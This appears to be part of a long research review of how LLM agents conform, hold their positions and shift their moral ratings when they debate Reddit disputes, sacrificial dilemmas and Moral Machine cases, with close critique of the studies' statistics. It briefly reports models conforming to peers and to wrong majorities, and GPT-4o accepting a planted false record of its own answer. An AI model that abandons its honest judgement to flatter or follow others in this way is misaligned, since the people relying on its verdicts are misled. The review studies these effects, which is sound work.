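| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | about 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | about 1.0 |

Suppose GPT is about to judge a dispute in the first round and has a 10% chance of answering "nobody is at fault". If the agent before it has just given that label, GPT's odds of giving it too are multiplied by 9.20, from 0.111 to about 1.02, which is a probability of 51%. From the same starting point, Gemini's probability would rise to 37%, while Claude's would stay at about 10%. If two agents had already given the label, GPT's odds would be multiplied by 9.20 twice, for a probability of 90%. This last figure depends on the statistical model's assumption that the second agent's label has the same effect as the first's.

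Inertia works in the same way. If GPT would otherwise give a label with probability 40%, having given it in the previous round raises that to 85%. A probability of 80% rises to 97%. GPT therefore keeps its labels in synchronous debates partly because of inertia and partly because of its strong general tendency to blame the other party.

Two large odds ratios help explain GPT's reversal. In a synchronous debate, GPT's odds of choosing a label are 8.31 times as high if that was its previous label, while each appearance of a competing label multiplies that label's odds by only about 1.3. In a round-robin debate, the competing label's odds are 9.20 times as high if the peer that has just spoken chose it, which is enough to cancel GPT's tendency to keep its previous label. That tendency is absent in the first round, when GPT has not yet given an answer.

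Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked whether these estimates depended on how they built their statistical model. They first gave each debate its own random leaning towards each label, in case something peculiar to a debate had pushed all its agents the same way. GPT's odds ratio for within-round conformity fell to about 6.2 and Gemini's to about 3.7, so the published figures may be too high, but the order of the three AI models stayed the same.

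Another version of the model let inertia and conformity reinforce each other, and it fitted the data better even after a penalty for its extra terms. In this version, a peer's label earlier in the round did not make Claude more likely to switch to that verdict. But if the peer had repeated Claude's label from the previous round, Claude's odds of keeping it were about 12 times higher, on top of its ordinary inertia. The simpler model, which gave Claude an odds ratio of 1.03, did not show this strong response to support.

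Low inertia doesn't necessarily mean open-mindedness, because the regression can't tell it apart from instability.

### Which values the agents cite

Agents that agree on a verdict might still have different reasons for it. To compare their reasons, Sachdeva and van Nuenen compiled a list of 48 values, such as "personal autonomy", "honest communication" and "empathy and understanding". They started from a catalogue that Anthropic researchers had built from people's conversations with AI. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each explanation with up to five values from the list.

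They measured the overlap between two agents' values by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of values both agents cite divided by the number of distinct values either cites. Two lists of five values with two in common have a similarity of 2/8, or 0.25. With three in common, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

The table covers synchronous debates. Its first two columns show the overlap in the first and last rounds, counting only debates that began in disagreement.

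| | Debates that reached agreement | Debates that never did | All rounds with matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.42 |

Overlap in values rose by 30% to 60% in the debates that reached agreement, compared with 6% to 18% in those that didn't. Even a 60% rise means only about one more shared value out of five.

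Sachdeva and van Nuenen find a strong link between converging on values and converging on a verdict, but this doesn't show that the values came first. An agent that switches to "nobody is at fault" has to explain its new verdict, and will probably cite the same values as anyone else defending it. The last column supports this reading. It mostly reflects agents that agreed from the start, and their values overlapped about as much as those of agents that reached agreement through discussion. Discussion seems to have added no overlap beyond what usually comes with sharing a verdict.

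The same caution applies to what the paper calls *inherited values*. An agent inherits a value when it changes its verdict and then cites a value that its opponent had cited in the first round but it had not. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT's concern for personal liberty, while GPT most often inherited empathy and understanding from Claude. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, the version presented at a 2025 workshop, concludes that some values are more effective than others at changing verdicts. To establish that, researchers would need to vary the values in an argument while keeping its verdict fixed.

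The classification is also rough. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the explanations twice, its two sets of answers had an average overlap of 0.64. Its overlap was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.53 with the open model Kimi K2.5. When one of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, the overlap was again 0.53. Two classifiers reading the same explanation agreed only slightly more than two debaters who wrote different explanations for the same verdict. These errors matter less in an average over many debates, and the main pattern held when GPT-5 did the classifying. But the errors make it risky to say which value changed an agent's verdict in a particular dispute.

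### Telling the agents to value agreement

The original prompt put the correct verdict ahead of consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reran the synchronous debates with a "balanced" prompt, which gave consensus and correctness equal importance and let agents change a verdict to reach agreement if that seemed reasonable. They also tried an adversarial prompt. The table shows how often each pair failed to agree.

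| | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

All three models changed their verdicts more often under the balanced prompt. GPT's rate rose about fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini, but it was still 40% below Claude's rate and 76% below Gemini's. A few sentences in the prompt could therefore weaken GPT's tendency to keep its verdict, so this tendency was not a fixed trait.

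The extra flexibility produced less agreement than one might expect. Deadlocks between GPT and Gemini fell by more than half, but those between Claude and GPT fell by only about three percentage points. The small difference for Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance, and an earlier version of the paper reverses the two figures for that pair.

One reason is that agents answering at the same time can swap positions. Suppose Gemini blames the poster and GPT blames the other party. If each reads the other's argument and switches to the other's verdict for the sake of agreement, they still disagree. This can't happen within a round of a round-robin debate, because the second agent sees the first one's new verdict before answering.

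Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the agents to emphasise empathy and understanding. GPT then cited this value in nearly half of its messages, up from about a quarter. Claude and Gemini went from about 30% to about 40%. A developer can thus quite easily change the values a group expresses, which is another reason not to treat those values as the models' settled convictions.

### Open and newer models

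Sachdeva and van Nuenen also paired each of the three main models with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with two sizes of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek favoured the poster more than GPT did, blaming the other party in 91% of disputes. Given these leanings, DeepSeek and GPT would agree on more than 70% of disputes even if their verdicts did not depend on the details, so DeepSeek would add little to GPT as a second opinion. The Llama models took part only in synchronous debates, so of the additional models, only DeepSeek could be tested for an effect of speaking order.

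The researchers ran each debate once. With 1,000 disputes, chance can't explain a gap as large as 90% versus 40%, but the verdict on any single dispute might well differ on a second run. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how stable models' judgements are when they judge alone. They altered the text of 2,939 posts from the same forum without changing the underlying moral conflict.

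A bigger limitation is the age of the models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not carry over to newer releases, many of which reason at length before answering. DeepSeek can do this too, but they ran it with reasoning turned off. Reasoning could plausibly reduce conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking models to reason first cut their conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% on questions with correct answers.

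Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested something close to inertia on both older and newer models, using 78 moral dilemmas and a seven-point scale. They told each model that it had previously given a rating that it had not in fact favoured. GPT-4o, released in 2024, then preferred the planted rating to its real one in 91% of cases, but in only 17% when the same rating was attributed to another AI. GPT-4o evidently favoured whatever the prompt presented as its own answer. In a similar test, GPT-5.4 accepted a false record of its own answer in only 12% of cases. If inertia in debates works the same way, it may be much weaker in recent models.

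In another of their experiments, a model rated a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned, and then rated the dilemma again. GPT-5.4 kept its first rating when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, the probability it gave to that rating fell by 0.38 on average. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini became more confident in its first rating even then. Both models had given a rating before reading any arguments, as agents do in a synchronous debate. GPT-4.1 was also hard to persuade under those conditions, and it gave way mainly when another agent spoke first.

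## Copies of one model discussing whether to harm one person to save more

In a *sacrificial dilemma*, someone can save several people only by harming one. A utilitarian approves the harm because it saves more people, while a *deontologist* may reject it because it breaks a moral rule. Groups of people tend to approve the harm more readily than individuals do, which researchers call the *utilitarian boost*. One team has reported a similar boost in AI agents that discuss these dilemmas with copies of themselves.

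### The boost in groups of people

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five that had to agree, and then alone again. Each time, they said whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule to benefit more people. The groups accepted this more often than their members did alone. In a second experiment, anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. The researchers concluded that groups were probably more accepting because of reduced stress.

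However, the members' private judgements were no more utilitarian after the discussion than before it. In the paper's highlights, which the blog Marginal Revolution (2021) reprinted, the psychologists describe people consenting to a group judgement that they "did not necessarily buy into personally". The members seem to have conformed without being persuaded. This is also a problem for the stress explanation. If lower anxiety makes people more willing to accept harm, their second private judgements should have shifted too, because they were still calmer than before when they gave them.

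Other psychologists explain the boost differently. Curşeu and colleagues (2021) attributed it to more rational thinking in groups. Lucas and Livingston (2014) found that pairs agreed to sacrifice one person more readily when they felt socially connected. Discussion also doesn't always favour the largest total benefit. When Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) had people discuss how to divide limited resources, the discussion drew their attention to whoever would end up with the least.

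### One dilemma in four versions

Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a lot about the outcome, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer acting to doing nothing. The *CNI model*, which Gawronski and Ng (2024) review in *Beyond Trolleyology*, separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

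Researchers write four versions of each dilemma to estimate all three. In a made-up example, a doctor has a patient who plans to deliberately infect dozens of other people.

| Version | What the doctor could do | What the patient would spread if he lived | Better consequences | Moral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kill him | A deadly disease | Act | Don't act |
| 2 | Kill him | A mild cold | Don't act | Don't act |
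| 3 | Cure him of a fatal illness | A mild cold | Act | Act |
| 4 | Cure him of a fatal illness | A deadly disease | Don't act | Act |

The CNI model assumes that a person chooses the better consequences with probability C. If consequences don't settle the matter, the person follows the norm with probability N. If the norm doesn't settle it either, the person does nothing with probability I. The chance of acting in each version is then

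- Version 1: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Version 2: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Version 3: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- Version 4: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6 for people judging alone. The table shows the chance of acting for them and for three imaginary groups that each differ from them in one respect.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
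|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 44% | 14% | 79% | 49% |
| Cares more about consequences (C = 0.4) | 52% | 12% | 82% | 42% |
| Cares less about norms (N = 0.2) | 52% | 22% | 66% | 36% |
| Less reluctant to act (I = 0.37) | 52% | 22% | 87% | 57% |

Version 1 is the classic sacrificial dilemma. All three groups show the same boost on it, so a researcher needs the other versions to tell the groups apart.

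Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* to compare individuals with groups. They found that groups of people were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to norms and no less reluctant to act. This counts against any version of the stress explanation in which calmer people mind breaking a rule less.

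### Six models in pairs and triads

Keshmirian also led the study of AI agents, which used six models released between September 2024 and April 2025: GPT-4.1 and the open models Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In each six-round discussion, two or three copies of one model spoke in turn and saw everything said so far. Keshmirian and colleagues told them to aim for consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. For comparison, each model also judged the dilemmas alone, writing one argument and one rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

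The main dilemmas were either *personal* or *impersonal*. In personal dilemmas, someone does the harm directly, as when a doctor poisons a patient who plans to spread a deadly disease. In impersonal ones, the harm is indirect, as when the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life.

Across both kinds of dilemma, ratings were higher in groups, with an estimated effect of 0.31. The estimate was 0.594 for personal dilemmas alone, and ratings for impersonal ones didn't change significantly. Pairs and triads didn't differ significantly.

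These estimates are log-odds, not points on the seven-point scale. Suppose a model judging alone rates some harmful act 5 or more 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. An estimate of 0.594 multiplies those odds by e^0.594, or about 1.81, giving odds of 0.45 and a probability of 31%. By assumption, the statistical model applies the same factor at every cutoff on the scale, so the odds of a rating of 3 or more also rise by a factor of 1.81. In a made-up set of ratings averaging 2.8, the average would rise to about 3.2. An estimate of 0.31 would raise the original 20% to only 25%.

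The table gives the effect for each model. Its last column applies the estimate to the same 20% starting point.

| Model | Estimate (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | Chance of 5 or more, if 20% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

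GPT-4.1's effect was significant only in groups of three. It was also the least willing to accept the harm when judging personal dilemmas alone, with an average rating of 2.66. QwQ was the most willing, at 3.56. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so a modest increase would make the harm seem less unacceptable but still not acceptable.

The analysis treats each agent's rating as an independent observation, although agents in the same discussion influence one another. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are. But the estimate for personal dilemmas is nearly twelve times its standard error, so correcting for this would probably not remove the effect.

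Results on other dilemmas were less uniform. Groups were more utilitarian on a set based on historical events, including in cases without killing. Another set compared harmful actions with harmful omissions, such as not telling a friend about a partner's betrayal. On the harmful actions, only Qwen3 and QwQ became significantly more utilitarian in groups, while Qwen2.5 shifted in the opposite direction. On the omissions, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became significantly less utilitarian in groups. The finding shared by all six models therefore concerns direct, personal harm rather than utilitarian judgement in general.

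### A discussion that went from 2 to 7

Keshmirian and colleagues published one complete discussion between two copies, about a wartime dilemma. A doctor who performs lethal experiments on people orders a parent to bring him one of their two children. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The copies rated how acceptable it would be to choose a child.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Private |
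|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Agent 1 began by mentioning the parent's complicity, the chance to save one child, and the duress the parent was under. Agent 2 developed the point about duress and gave a slightly higher rating. In round two it called the choice an act of "moral resilience", a phrase both agents kept using. Agent 2 later raised its rating from 5 to 6, citing mostly the same points and the possibility of "personal growth" after the trauma. Neither agent lowered its rating or argued at length that the parent should refuse.

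Most of these arguments aren't utilitarian. Duress is a reason to excuse the parent however many lives are saved. A deontologist could sympathize with the parent without thinking that saving more lives justifies handing over a child. Keshmirian and colleagues treat a higher acceptability rating as more utilitarian, but in this discussion it seems to reflect growing sympathy at least as much as greater concern for the number of lives saved.

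To check whether the agents' ratings generally matched their reasoning, the researchers asked 112 people in the US to rate how utilitarian a sample of the arguments was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the agents' acceptability ratings. The agents' ratings therefore capture some utilitarian reasoning, but much of the variation in them could reflect other reasons.

In the human experiments, people went along with a more utilitarian group verdict, but their private judgements afterwards hadn't changed. The AI agents' final ratings, such as Agent 1's 7, were also private, yet they still showed the utilitarian boost. Keshmirian and colleagues describe the human and AI boosts as similar, but the closest human equivalent to an agent's final rating is the second private judgement, which showed no boost.

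### More impartial, or more willing to harm?

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the models reached similar verdicts for different reasons. To test this, they used the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues published in 2018. It measures two attitudes separately:

- *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone. Someone high on this would agree that people ought to give money they don't need to strangers who need it more.
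- *Instrumental harm* is a willingness to harm some people as a means of helping others.

A person can have one attitude without the other. Someone who gives half their income to strangers might still refuse to kill one person to save five.

The agents discussed statements from the scale and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The July 2025 preprint gives these group-versus-solo estimates, with "n.s." for those that aren't statistically significant:

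| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (n.s.) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (n.s.) | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.43 (n.s.) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

According to the equations in the preprint and its appendix, a positive estimate means higher ratings in groups. If so, three models became less impartial after discussion, none became significantly more impartial, and five became more willing to endorse harm. Yet Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial beneficence rose significantly when they combined the models, and their abstract offers "enhanced impartiality" as one explanation of the boost.

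Perhaps the table has its signs reversed and shows solo scores minus group scores. GPT-4.1, Llama and QwQ would then have become more impartial, as the text claims. But five models would have become less willing to endorse harming people as a means, even though they rated such harm as more acceptable in the personal dilemmas. This is possible, since a model may reject a general statement and still approve a particular case, but it would need explaining.

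Other parts of the preprint don't settle which reading is right. The title of one chart gives the direction as group to solo, but according to its caption, positive values mean stronger endorsement in groups. Elsewhere, the text describes a negative estimate for QwQ and a positive one for GPT-4.1 as shifts in the same, more utilitarian direction. The harm scores themselves may also be faulty. In the check with human raters, the agents' ratings rose with the human ones for every type of dilemma listed except instrumental harm, where the correlation was −0.39. That figure comes from only six arguments, so it may well be due to chance.

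The later versions are more cautious but don't resolve the contradiction. In the abstract of the published conference paper, Keshmirian and colleagues write that the groups showed "diverse profiles", with impartiality as one example. On their conference poster, they describe GPT-4.1 as an "impartial utilitarian", which fits the reversed signs, but they give no new estimates from the scale. In the preprint, they had described the same model as generally deontological but willing to make exceptions when the benefit was large. It therefore remains unclear whether discussion made any of the models more impartial.

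The CNI results have a similar problem. Across all the models, only version 3, in which both the consequences and the norm favour acting, showed a significant rise. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction, and say that it mirrors the human finding. But greater sensitivity to consequences should raise version 1 at least as much as version 3. In the made-up example above, it raised version 1 by eight percentage points and version 3 by three. A rise only in version 3 would fit better with greater sensitivity to both consequences and norms, because those two changes have opposite effects in version 1.

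The text on Llama also describes version 3 as the case with the worst overall outcomes, which contradicts the preprint's definition of that version. The preprint compares ratings within each version instead of reporting estimates of C, N and I, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Rokosz and colleagues. The evidence that discussion raises ratings on personal dilemmas is much stronger than the evidence about why it does so.

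### What copies can learn from one another

Copies of one model have the same training, and in these discussions they read the same dilemma, so none of them knows a fact that the others lack. But because their answers are partly random, one copy may still raise a consideration that another could have raised but didn't.

Choi and colleagues' proof suggests that discussion wouldn't move the copies' average if they only counted one another's verdicts. Something else must therefore contribute to the boost on personal dilemmas, such as the content of the arguments, the instructions or the amount of text.

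*Understanding Bias Reinforcement in LLM Agents Debate* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues) argues that debate among copies amplifies a model's biases because every agent reasons in the same way. GPT-4.1 and QwQ both leaned towards "unacceptable" when judging alone, so simply amplifying that leaning would have lowered their ratings, the opposite of the boost. Bias could explain the boost only if it affected the arguments the models produced. For instance, a model might give the act a low rating at first but then generate new excuses for a desperate parent more readily than new objections.

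The boost could also partly reflect movement towards the middle of the scale. A rating of 2 can fall by only one point but rise by five, so a discussion that only made ratings less extreme would raise low ones. This can't explain the published discussion, where the rating went well past the midpoint. To test whether it explains the average effect, researchers could look at harmful acts that a model alone rates above 4. If groups rated those acts lower, discussion would be moderating the models' views rather than making them more utilitarian.

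Polite language may also have played a part. One automatic classifier labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as expressing approval. Another detected disgust in 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group ones. Keshmirian and colleagues connect this change in emotional language to the utilitarian shift, much as the human study connected the boost to lower anxiety. But agents in the published discussion repeatedly opened their turns by praising each other's thoughtfulness, which a classifier could label as approval even if the agent's view of the harm hadn't changed.

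Current training also may not prepare models to learn from such exchanges. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that reasoning training usually has models solve problems in isolation. It proposes also training a model on answers it gives after reading several different solutions. This method is best suited to problems whose solutions can be right or wrong, so it would be hard to apply to a sacrificial dilemma.

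### Would one model shift by thinking for longer?

In the main comparison, a solo agent wrote one argument, while each agent in a group wrote six, read its partners' arguments, and then wrote a final reflection. The group might have differed simply because it produced more text. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) argues that debating with copies makes a model generate far more text, which alone improves the accuracy of its answers, so a fair test must let a single model generate the same amount. Extra text could also affect moral ratings, although nobody can say in advance in which direction.

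Keshmirian and colleagues tested this explanation by having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. They describe the test on their poster but don't give the result there. According to a third-party summary of the conference paper, they found no significant boost from this "self-debate". If so, more thinking isn't enough to produce the effect, and something about the exchange between agents matters.

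Self-debate also differs from group discussion in its instructions. A model told to criticise its own argument looks for faults, while agents told to reach a consensus look for common ground. A closer test would show a solo model the same discussion with every turn labelled as its own earlier thinking. That would remove the other agents but keep the arguments and the length the same. Researchers could also use the first speaker's opening rating in each group as a baseline. That agent has seen the group instructions but no one else's opinion, so any difference from its solo rating would come from the instructions. The effect of instructions can be large, as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Reddit disputes.

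The two reasoning models also offer some indirect evidence. According to VentureBeat, Google researchers found that models such as QwQ simulate a debate between different perspectives even when reasoning alone. QwQ gave the highest solo ratings on personal dilemmas, as one would expect if internal debate raises them. But Qwen3, which also reasons before answering, gave solo ratings close to those of Llama, which doesn't. Both reasoning models still gave higher ratings in groups, so reasoning alone didn't replace discussion.

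Private reflection seems to affect people's moral judgements differently from group discussion. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which Ng and colleagues used the CNI model to study people who reflected on their reasons by themselves. Reflection made them more sensitive to moral norms, whereas Rokosz and colleagues found that group discussion made participants more sensitive to consequences.

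### Changing who is in the pair

Keshmirian and colleagues also tested pairs of different models. Pairs of the same model showed a boost of 0.29 in this experiment, while pairs from different model families shifted the other way, by −0.30. Mixing models of different sizes gave an estimate of 1.40, which is a large boost under the poster's stated convention. However, the third-party summary describes it as a shift towards deontology, so its direction is uncertain. These comparisons depend on which models are in each pair, because the models started from different solo ratings.

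Another experiment kept the model the same but told each agent how to reason. When one agent reasoned as a deontologist and the other as a utilitarian, their ratings fell by 0.32 between the first round and the joint judgement. When both reasoned as deontologists, their ratings rose by 0.38. Both changes are measured from the first round, so differences between solo and group instructions can't explain them.

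The rise among deontologists is easier to explain if discussion softens a strict first verdict, as it did in the case of the parent, than if it makes agents more utilitarian, since neither agent was told to argue for the greater good. The poster gives no result for two utilitarians, who would presumably start with high ratings. A further rise in their ratings would suggest that discussion favours utilitarian conclusions, while a fall would suggest that it pulls agents away from whichever extreme they start at.

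## Five models debating whom a self-driving car should spare

Todorov and colleagues asked whether discussion brings a group of agents closer to people, whose preferences they took from the Moral Machine.

### How the Moral Machine measures a preference

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected the data for *The Moral Machine experiment* from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a self-driving car that was about to crash. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Most dilemmas focused on one difference between the groups: species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The program also varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

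To measure how much each of these nine factors mattered, the researchers calculated its *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the share of young groups that people spare minus the share of old groups, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose people judge 100 dilemmas, each with a young group and an old one, and spare the young group in 80. The effect of age is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The effect would be 1 if people always spared the young, −1 if they always spared the old, and 0 if they ignored age.

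The real effect of age was 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the young group about 75% of the time. This is a population average, so it could mean that most people lean mildly towards the young, or that three-quarters of them always spare the young and the rest always spare the old.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, presented the dilemmas as text to four models of that year. Most shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they were often more uncompromising. GPT-4, for example, favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than people did. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the preferences of single models as almost deterministic. Models can therefore be more extreme than people even before they debate.

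### Agreement in 947 dilemmas out of 1,000

Todorov and colleagues followed Takemoto's method with five models from 2024 and 2025: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. Their manuscript is on the website of Alexander Müller, one of its four authors. He lists it on his *Publications* page among his master's course projects at the University of Groningen, separately from his papers, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

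The researchers set the models' randomness to zero and told the agents to try to converge on the best answer. In their private first votes, all five agreed in 36.4% of the 1,000 dilemmas. After up to five rounds of debate, they agreed in 94.7%.

First votes were unanimous in about 63% of the dilemmas about the number of lives, 45% of those about species and 21% of those about age. Todorov and colleagues give much lower figures, such as 26.9% for the number of lives, but these must be shares of the 364 unanimous cases rather than rates for each type of dilemma, because their six figures add up to 100%.

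Only 65 of the 636 debates ended after the first round, while 349 ended after the second. The agents may have had little to respond to in the first round. In one published debate, Grok wrote in that round that it had received no specific contributions from the other agents.

Starting in the minority multiplied an agent's odds of changing its vote by about 27. If an agent in the majority had a 5% chance of changing, a similar agent in the minority would have a 58% chance. Every extra 100 words of argument was also associated with about five times the odds of a change. Todorov and colleagues think this suggests that longer messages are more persuasive, but difficult dilemmas might produce both longer messages and more changes of mind.

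Qwen changed its vote most often, in 34.4% of dilemmas, compared with 10.1% for Grok. Much of this difference arose because Qwen began in the minority more often than any other model, in 29.1% of dilemmas. After adjusting for whether a model began in the minority, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments, GPT-4.1 mini was the most likely to change its vote.

In one of the dilemmas where Qwen changed its vote, three children were crossing on a red signal and three elderly people were crossing on green in the other lane. The other four models voted to spare the elderly people because they were obeying the law. Qwen voted to spare the children, though its first explanation was muddled and partly supported the other side. In the next round it argued more clearly that children are less responsible for breaking rules and have longer futures. It then switched to sparing the elderly people.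 It began its last message by noting that most agents had converged on that option, then repeated several of their reasons, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it conformed or was persuaded.

Many people might have agreed with Qwen's first vote. In the Moral Machine data, respondents favored sparing the young more strongly than they favored sparing the lawful.

### Where the group moved away from people

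Todorov and colleagues measured how far the models were from people by averaging the absolute difference between the models' effect and the human effect across the nine factors. The average was 0.209 for the first votes and 0.315 for the joint verdicts.

The last column of the table gives the published distances. The other columns are calculated from those distances and the published effects for each agent. Each row names the preference that a positive number represents.

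| Preference for sparing | People | First votes, pooled | Joint verdicts | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.030 → 0.368 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | −0.41 | −0.64 | 0.758 → 0.995 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.064 → 0.258 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.010 → 0.169 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | −0.38 | −0.48 | 0.475 → 0.578 |
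| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.032 → 0.095 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.057 → 0.085 |
| Young over old | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.341 → 0.280 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.112 → 0.005 |

Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate makes views extreme, as the agents abandon graded preferences for simple rules such as "always save humans". The results for species and number of lives fit this description well, since the first votes were close to people's preferences and the joint verdicts went far past them.

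On age and gender, the group's preferences moved closer to people's. Todorov and colleagues suggest that real disagreement on these questions led to more balanced argument. A simpler explanation is that these two preferences also became stronger, which brought them closer to people's because they had started out weaker.

The account fits status and fitness less well. The group cared less about both after the debate, which moved its preferences further from people's.

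The figures for lawfulness probably have the wrong sign. Under Takemoto's convention, a negative number means sparing people who break the law, so the group would strongly prefer to save jaywalkers. But in the dilemma with the children, all five agents ended up choosing to spare the people crossing legally. In the only other debate that Todorov and colleagues printed, the final vote was three to two for sparing a woman crossing on green over a man crossing on red. Qwen, the only model with a positive effect for lawfulness, was also the only one whose first vote went against the lawful pedestrians in both debates.

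With the sign corrected, the average distance would be about 0.130 before debate and 0.236 after it. Both are smaller than the published figures, but the increase is still 0.106.

### Qwen and the other four

Pooling the first votes also makes the models look closer to people than most of them were. On species, Grok's effect was 1.00, meaning it always saved the humans, while Llama's was 0.14. Such differences cancel out in the pooled figure of 0.61, which is therefore near the human 0.58.

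The table below gives each model's own distance from people, averaged over the nine factors.

| | First votes | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.111 | 0.320 |
| Grok | 0.277 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.310 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek | 0.313 | 0.305 |
| Llama | 0.373 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.277 | 0.313 |

The average model therefore moved away from people by much less than the headline comparison suggests, and the increase in average distance came almost entirely from Qwen. Without Qwen, the average would have fallen slightly, from 0.318 to 0.311. Correcting the sign for lawfulness would change Qwen's figures to about 0.16 and 0.24. Qwen would still have started closest to people, but the debate would have moved it away from them by less than half as much.

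A developer who wanted verdicts close to people's would have done better to use Qwen alone, if they could have identified it in advance. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) offers some guidance on choosing such a model. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations one at a time, nearly all of them released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models' verdicts were generally closer to people's, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. He didn't test groups, so it isn't clear from his results whether debate would move these models' verdicts away from people's, as it did Qwen's.

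### Would counting the first votes have done the same?

The headline comparison is also flawed because the 0.209 comes from pooling 5,000 individual votes, while the 0.315 comes from 1,000 joint verdicts. Combining five votes into one verdict makes preferences look stronger even if the agents never communicate, for the same reason that majorities are so reliable in the jury theorem.

If five independent agents each spare the young group with probability 0.8, their pooled votes give an effect of 0.60. Their majority spares it with probability 0.942, as in the earlier jury-theorem example, which gives an effect of 0.88 even though no agent has become more extreme.

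The effect of age would also rise among people, from 0.49 to about 0.78, if groups of five visitors to the Moral Machine decided each dilemma by majority vote and every dilemma divided people in the same proportion. By this measure, the groups would be 0.29 away from human preferences on age without having discussed anything. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that no data exist on how people answer these dilemmas after deliberating.

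A majority vote can also weaken a preference. Suppose each agent spares a high-status group 95% of the time when only that group is crossing legally, but 20% of the time when only the other group is. If both situations are equally common, the effect of status is 0.15. Under a majority of five, the 95% becomes 99.9% and the 20% becomes 5.8%, so the effect of status falls to about 0.06 because lawfulness now decides nearly every case. Counting votes could therefore produce even the weaker preferences on status and fitness, which agents becoming more extreme doesn't easily explain.

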